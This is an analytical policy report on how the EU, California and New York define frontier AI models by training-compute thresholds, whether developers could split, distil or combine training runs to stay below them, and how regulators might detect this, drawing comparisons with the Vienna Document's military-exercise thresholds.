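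The law sets a separate test for the company. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Because it includes intended use, the definition covers a developer at the start of a large run. A frontier developer is "large", and has further duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

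New York's RAISE Act originally required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, but the final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

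| Law | Threshold | Unit | What it adds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | above 10²⁶ | model | no specific clause |
| EU AI Act | above 10²⁵ | model | all computation used for its training |
| California, SB 53 | above 10²⁶ | model, then developer | original run and later modifications |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | above 10²⁶ | model, then developer | follows California |

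The thresholds have not changed. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, October 2026) still gave 10²⁵ for the EU and 10²⁶ for California and New York. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Further changes are likely. California's first official report on updating its definitions is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state still has to make. On 18 November, officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If those standards had no compute threshold, developers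 could not avoid them by splitting up their training. The standards are only proposals so far, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued on 30 November that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers. He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

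Some leading models need far less than that. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) pointed to a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more. If the statement is accurate, many of Anthropic's models are below California's threshold without splitting, much as most modern exercises are below the Vienna Document's. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

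### How the unit differs from a single activity

The Vienna Document groups troops into a single activity by whether they share an exercise and a command, while the AI laws group computation by whether it went into the same model. The AI test is usually easier to apply. Two brigades can train near each other without belonging to one exercise, but whether a second stage of training started from the first stage's parameters has a definite answer.

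The AI laws also add up compute across training stages, whereas the Vienna Document's thresholds apply to an exercise's peak size. Three stages of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP count as 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if a year passes between them. Adding the stages together makes sense because a model keeps what it learned earlier, while soldiers who have gone home no longer threaten a neighbour.

Unlike the Vienna Document, the AI laws are enforceable. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, and a court could decide a dispute about what belongs in the total.

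### Four ways to divide the work

The four invented cases below show how much the wording covers. They give compute as a percentage of the applicable threshold, so 100 per cent means 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. New York's definition of a frontier model follows California's.

**Training in stages.** A developer trains a model with 60 per cent of the threshold and releases it. Six months later it continues training the same model with another 60 per cent and releases the result under a new name.

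Both laws count the stages together, because the EU's total is cumulative and California's includes later modifications. The total is therefore 120 per cent of the threshold. The new name makes no difference, just as renaming half of an exercise does not make it a separate one. But the first release was below the threshold, so the developer had no duty to treat it as a larger model unless it already planned the second stage. Under California's definition, intending to use more compute on the same model would have been enough to create that duty from the start.

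**Training a smaller model on a large model's answers.** A developer uses 90 per cent of the compute threshold to train a large model, 5 per cent to generate answers with it, and 30 per cent to train a smaller model on those answers. This technique, called distillation, can give the smaller model much of the large model's ability. The three steps together use 125 per cent of the threshold.

In the EU, the compute used to generate the answers counts towards the smaller model, because recital 111 mentions synthetic data. That brings the smaller model's total to 35 per cent. It is unclear whether the 90 per cent used to train the large model also counts, since that training arguably helped to improve the smaller one. The more natural reading is that it does not, at least when the large model also has a use of its own. The developer used that compute to train a different model, and would otherwise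 have to count it again for every smaller model that learned from the large one.

When a small model is distilled from a large one, California's definition probably doesn't count the large model's training. The small model has its own parameters and its own original training run, so it is not a modification of the large one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. New York's final version follows California's definition, which has no such clause.

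The answer matters less if the teacher itself is above the threshold. In California, the teacher's developer is then a frontier developer even if it only uses the teacher internally, though the smaller model is still not a frontier model. The EU's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer might therefore argue that it had no duties for a teacher it never released, at least if it used the teacher only for development.

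**Separately trained parts.** A developer trains two specialist models, one for programming and one for biology, each using 60 per cent of the compute threshold. It then combines them into one model by adding a small component that sends each token to the right specialist.

The EU probably counts both parts, because they are now in the same model and the computation used for "its training" most naturally includes the training of everything in it. California's law is less clear because it refers to "the original training run", while this model had two, and neither was a modification of the other. A regulator could answer that the law lists what the count must include, that the count may include more, and that the finished model did take 120 per cent to train. That is the better reading, but a developer could reasonably dispute it.

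If both specialists started as copies of one base model, the base should count only once. For example, if the base took 50 per cent and each specialist another 10, the combined model took 70 per cent, not 120.

The parts do not count together if they remain two models and ordinary software passes questions between them, even if users notice no difference. The EU's rule covers models and treats the systems that contain them separately. California also measures the compute of a model, not of a product.

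One company trains a model with 60 per cent of the threshold and hands it to an unrelated company, which continues training it with another 60 per cent.

The EU probably counts the parts together here. The second company uses as much compute as the original training did, far above the one-third mark, so the Commission would presume that the company had become the provider of a new model. That model's cumulative total is 120 per cent of the threshold. The result is less certain if the shares are unequal. If the first company uses 90 per cent and the second 20, the total is 110 per cent, but the second company has added less than a quarter of the original compute. The second company is probably not a provider, and the first company's model was below the threshold at handover. The Commission could still find a significant change or designate the model.

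Under California's law, the model appears to be a frontier model because its training used 120 per cent of the threshold. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used, and each company has used only 60 per cent. Read literally, the law would cover the model but neither company. A joint venture would probably count as one person if it did all the training itself.

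The same problem could arise if a corporate group split a training run between subsidiaries. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenues toward whether a developer is large, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates' compute. A court might still treat two subsidiaries that carried out one plan as a single developer. The Vienna Document is stricter, since the natural reading requires each host of a joint exercise to count the other's troops.

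| Case | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training in stages | counts together | counts together |
| Large model teaches a smaller one | answers count; teacher's training unclear, probably not | probably does not count together |
| Parts joined in one model | probably counts together | unclear |
| Two companies, equal shares | probably counts together | counts for the model, but apparently for neither company |

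### A rule about purpose

All these definitions depend only on what a developer did, but American bank reporting law also depends on why a customer acted. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, and must add together a customer's cash deposits on the same business day if they know about them. A customer could avoid this rule by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, but since 1986 it has been a crime to "structure" transactions in order to evade the report.

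The two deposits are legal if a shop took in $9,000 each day, but they are an offence if the owner had $18,000 on Monday and split it to avoid the report, even if the money was honestly earned.

Prosecutors have to prove that purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler had paid a casino debt with cashier's cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report.

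Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 has a comparable offence for training compute. Such an offence would help most with distillation and with work shared between companies, where the wording leaves gaps. A company that stopped at 90 per cent of the threshold and passed its model to a partner to avoid reporting would be liable whatever the partner's share, but not if it chose the partner for its expertise. Both arrangements could look the same from outside, and developers have a legitimate reason to distil models because smaller ones are cheaper to run. Prosecutors would probably need internal messages or witnesses to prove intent.

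Under a purpose rule, the argument about Zapad and Ladoga in 2009 would also have been mainly about whether Russia separated the two exercises to keep observers away, rather than about who commanded them.

Rules about purpose can also catch people with little to hide. Small businesses complained that the US tax authority had seized their money for structuring alone. In 2019, Congress responded by limiting such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the owner had structured it to conceal another crime. An AI law could similarly limit the offence to developers who split their training to avoid a specific duty, such as a safety evaluation.

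If a distilled or jointly trained model is capable enough, the Commission can designate it as falling under the stricter rules even though its official total is below 10²⁵. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone split the training on purpose, but it must find out about the model and assess what it can do.

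## Whether splitting a training run would pay and be noticed

Splitting a training run benefits a developer only if it costs less than the duties it avoids. That seems unlikely for the largest models, because the run would have to be split into many parts, which are hard to combine into one strong model. Developers have easier ways to stay below a threshold, and most of these also make business sense, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer is being efficient or evading the rules.

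### What a developer would save

Crossing a threshold brings duties that include safety evaluations and incident reports. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls such duties a "compliance tax" when they fall on models that pose no catastrophic risk, but gives no figure for the cost.

The price of training is better documented. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million. If splitting a run of that size wasted a tenth of the computation, the developer would lose $50 million, not counting any loss of quality. Splitting would pay only if the duties cost more than that.

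The motive for splitting is probably strongest among smaller companies whose runs fall just over the threshold. David Sacks objected to a federal threshold of 10²⁵ partly because well-funded laboratories could absorb fixed costs more easily, EconoTimes reported. In California, smaller companies have less to gain from splitting, since the strictest rules apply only to companies with large revenues.

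A developer in the EU can also try to avoid the duties openly. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It can also press for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to this.

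At least one leading developer has asked for stricter coverage. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders overestimate the compute behind its Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He added that since June the company had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, which would probably bring in more Claude models. This proposal would spare smaller developers, unlike the rules burdening smaller rivals that large companies sometimes welcome. One company's recommendation is weak evidence of what other developers want.

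### How many parts a run would need

A run at five times the threshold must be split into at least six parts to stay below it, because five equal parts would each be exactly at the threshold. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, five times California's threshold and fifty times the EU's. The table shows the same calculation for four earlier models, using estimates Epoch AI published in 2025.

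| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Fewest parts below 10²⁵ | Fewest parts below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 7 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 16 | 2 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 47 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 51 | 6 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so the model may not have passed California's threshold. Public figures for late-2026 models are even less certain, since Sacks's figure for leading models is more than ten times what Anthropic reported for most of its own.

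Smaller models are easier to split. Of the 25 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for which Epoch AI gave a compute estimate in 2025, nine were below twice the threshold, so splitting each training run in two would have been enough to keep both parts under it. The Zapad exercises exceeded the Vienna Document's observation threshold by similar ratios. The 22,300 troops declared in 2013 were 1.7 times that threshold, and RUSI's highest count for 2017, about 48,000, was 3.7 times.

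If thresholds stay fixed, splitting also becomes harder each year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A developer that has to split a training run into six parts now would need 26 parts for next year's model if it kept to that pace.

### Why the parts do not add up

Two brigades that train separately can still fight in the same war, and each keeps the skills it practised, though they may cooperate less well. But training six models separately doesn't produce one model with six times the training, because each has to learn the basics of language for itself.

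Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, roughly estimate the loss in performance with a rule from earlier experiments that a language model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. With a sixth of the compute, the error is 6^0.15, or about 1.31, times as large. Strictly, the rule applies only to error that more training can remove. Even so, a 31 per cent increase is large compared with the 2 per cent improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos treat as statistically significant.

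A developer could try to combine separately trained models. In a 2018 experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, several specialist agents taught a new agent through reinforcement learning. The new agent needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch, and eventually surpassed that agent's final performance by 42 per cent. But the specialists also had to be trained, and the experiment didn't involve large language models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe no case in which several language models, each below a threshold, together equalled one model trained with their combined compute.

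The evidence for distillation is stronger. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten. That seems optimistic as a general figure, because it rests partly on student models that are much smaller than their teachers and may be less capable. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. At that rate, a run at five times the threshold would still use twice the threshold. Distillation also needs a strong teacher, so it moves much of the compute to another model.

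Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this reduced the compute needed by 20 to 76 per cent, mostly for models far smaller than today's. Even with the largest reduction, a run that would otherwise use five times the threshold would still exceed it by 20 per cent.

Spreading one run over several sites costs much less, but it still produces a single model, so all the computation should be counted in one total. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were both trained across multiple clusters of chips.

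### Easier ways to stay below a threshold

Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has reduced the need for large runs far more than splitting could. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later stages. According to Epoch AI, new methods for training models to reason let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on later training.

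At that rate, a run that would have used five times a threshold's compute would use about half the threshold, and the developer would still have one model. The tenfold figure is rough and varies between tests of ability. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many tasks. It attributes this to pressure on OpenAI from competitors, because improving a smaller model was faster. A regulator that saw only the lower total could not tell whether a developer had cut compute for commercial reasons or to avoid duties.

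Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary, because developers could not expand the later stages so quickly for much more than a year. But reinforcement learning still matters at the end of 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in December that reinforcement learning now drives capability gains more than pre-training does. Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies coordinate on a limit tied to pre-training.

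Another option is to spend more computation on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for about 100 times less training compute. They doubt that developers would do this just to avoid regulation, because every answer would then cost more. Neither the EU nor California counts this computation towards the training total.

Splitting is therefore a small part of a larger problem for regulators, because capable models can fall below the threshold without any evasion. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The EU is less exposed because the Commission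 can also designate capable models that fall below its threshold.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had earlier argued for using thresholds as an initial filter to identify models for closer examination. They also considered alternatives, including capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts total compute for more efficient methods. A filter can miss some models and still be useful if regulators have another way to find them.

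Pistillo and Villalobos would change the filter itself by counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether the developer does it all at once or in instalments. This would stop a developer from avoiding the count by continuing a model's training in small steps. They would ignore fine-tuning that totals less than 15 per cent, because regulators could not follow every small change. Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

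They make two proposals for distillation. The first would regulate the student whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for models that learn from others, to 10²⁴ in the EU. The first is better founded because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how much compute distillation saves. The second is based on the most optimistic estimate and could cover many models that gained only a little from a teacher.

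The Center for Data Innovation proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead of compute, and update it regularly. Developers would then gain nothing by splitting a run. But they would find it harder to know before training whether the law would apply, and making that easy to predict was one of the main reasons for choosing compute.

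### Estimating training compute from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can estimate its training compute. If the developer discloses the hardware, they can also estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed actually achieved, usually 30 to 50 per cent. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of OpenAI's ImageGPT, whose training was equivalent to running one V100 chip for about 2,500 days. At 30 per cent of the chip's top speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

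When a developer publishes neither, analysts can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute and read off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score.

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three margins, within which it expects the true figure to lie 90 per cent of the time.

| Label | Margin in either direction | Typical basis |
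|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | published figures, or hardware details with few assumptions |
| Likely | 10 times | an important detail is missing |
| Speculative | 31 times | plausible ranges for unpublished details |

Epoch AI also tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Epoch AI listed 22 other models that it believed were below the threshold, but it could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

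These margins are too wide for outsiders to check a developer's report of a figure just below a threshold. If a run were split into six parts that each used five-sixths of the permitted amount, an outside estimate for one part could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5 times the threshold, even with the narrowest margin.

A successfully combined model would be easier to notice. If it performed like one trained with five times the threshold, its scores would be too high for the small amount of compute its developer reported. That would justify questions, but an unusually efficient developer would produce the same mismatch. The benchmark method also works poorly for models that reason at length before answering, so Epoch AI did not apply it to OpenAI's o1.

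### What records and insiders could add

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also estimates how much hardware each company uses, by combining companies' statements about electrical power with financial filings and studies of data centres. It puts Anthropic's use in December 2025 at the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 842,000 to 1,717,000.

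This resembles an order-of-battle count and has the same weakness as RUSI's forecast for Zapad 2017, for which RUSI counted whole formations. A company's total hardware does not show how much of it the company used for any one model. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1.19 million of them reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days. Over a year, the difference between Epoch AI's lower and upper figures for Anthropic would be enough for about a hundred runs of that size.

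A regulator that obtained cloud companies' usage records could check a developer's reported total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which know which chips a customer used and for how long. If a customer had several suppliers, the regulator would need to combine their records to get the full total. Usage records alone would not show whether two jobs trained the same model. Google and Meta operate their own data centres, so no outside supplier holds a second set of records for them.

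An auditor inside the company could see more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chips, hours, model and data for every computing job. They designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI research, but the same log could show that two apparently separate jobs contributed to one model. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be far better than a factor of three, though the figure is a projection and companies have yet to adopt the system.

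A regulator would need only the logs to apply an ordinary threshold. Under a rule about purpose, it would also need employees to come forward with what they know, because logs would not show why a company divided its work.

### Disputed figures

Pistillo and Villalobos present the loopholes they describe as possibilities and name no developer that has used one to avoid a threshold. Epoch AI's accounts of how it estimates training compute do not record a case of splitting either, but they include cases where an outside estimate and the developer's own figure fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

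Inflection AI, for example, said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of the compute of GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. Epoch AI nevertheless listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model for which the company had reported that amount. There is no sign that Inflection AI was trying to avoid regulation.

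Anthropic has corrected outsiders more than once. In a note posted by Willison (2025), a writer said the company had contacted them to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In December 2026, McCandlish made the same kind of correction for most of that year's models. As with Zapad, the official figures were lower than outsiders had assumed. But Anthropic was arguing for a lower threshold at the time, so its low figures are poor evidence that it wanted to escape regulation.

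### How far the comparison with Zapad goes

Both Russia and AI developers report figures that outsiders cannot check precisely. The official total for Zapad 2017 was 2 per cent below the observation threshold, and no order-of-battle count was accurate enough to test a gap that small. Estimates of training compute have much wider margins of error. Analysts can show that a total is probably far above a threshold, but they need records or access to judge one close to it.

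Splitting would probably help a developer less than it helps Russia. Russia could divide an exercise on paper and leave the troops' training almost unchanged, whereas a developer would have to change how it trains the model and would probably get a worse one. If the developer then joined the parts, they would count together under the most natural reading of the EU's rule. Anyone with access to a released model can also test what it can do, but Russia's neighbours have no comparable way to test its army.

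The closest parallel to Zapad is a large model that a company never releases and uses only to teach smaller ones. It resembles a higher headquarters directing several supposedly independent exercises, since outsiders see the smaller models but not what connects them. Pistillo and Villalobos note that whether this would work depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models.
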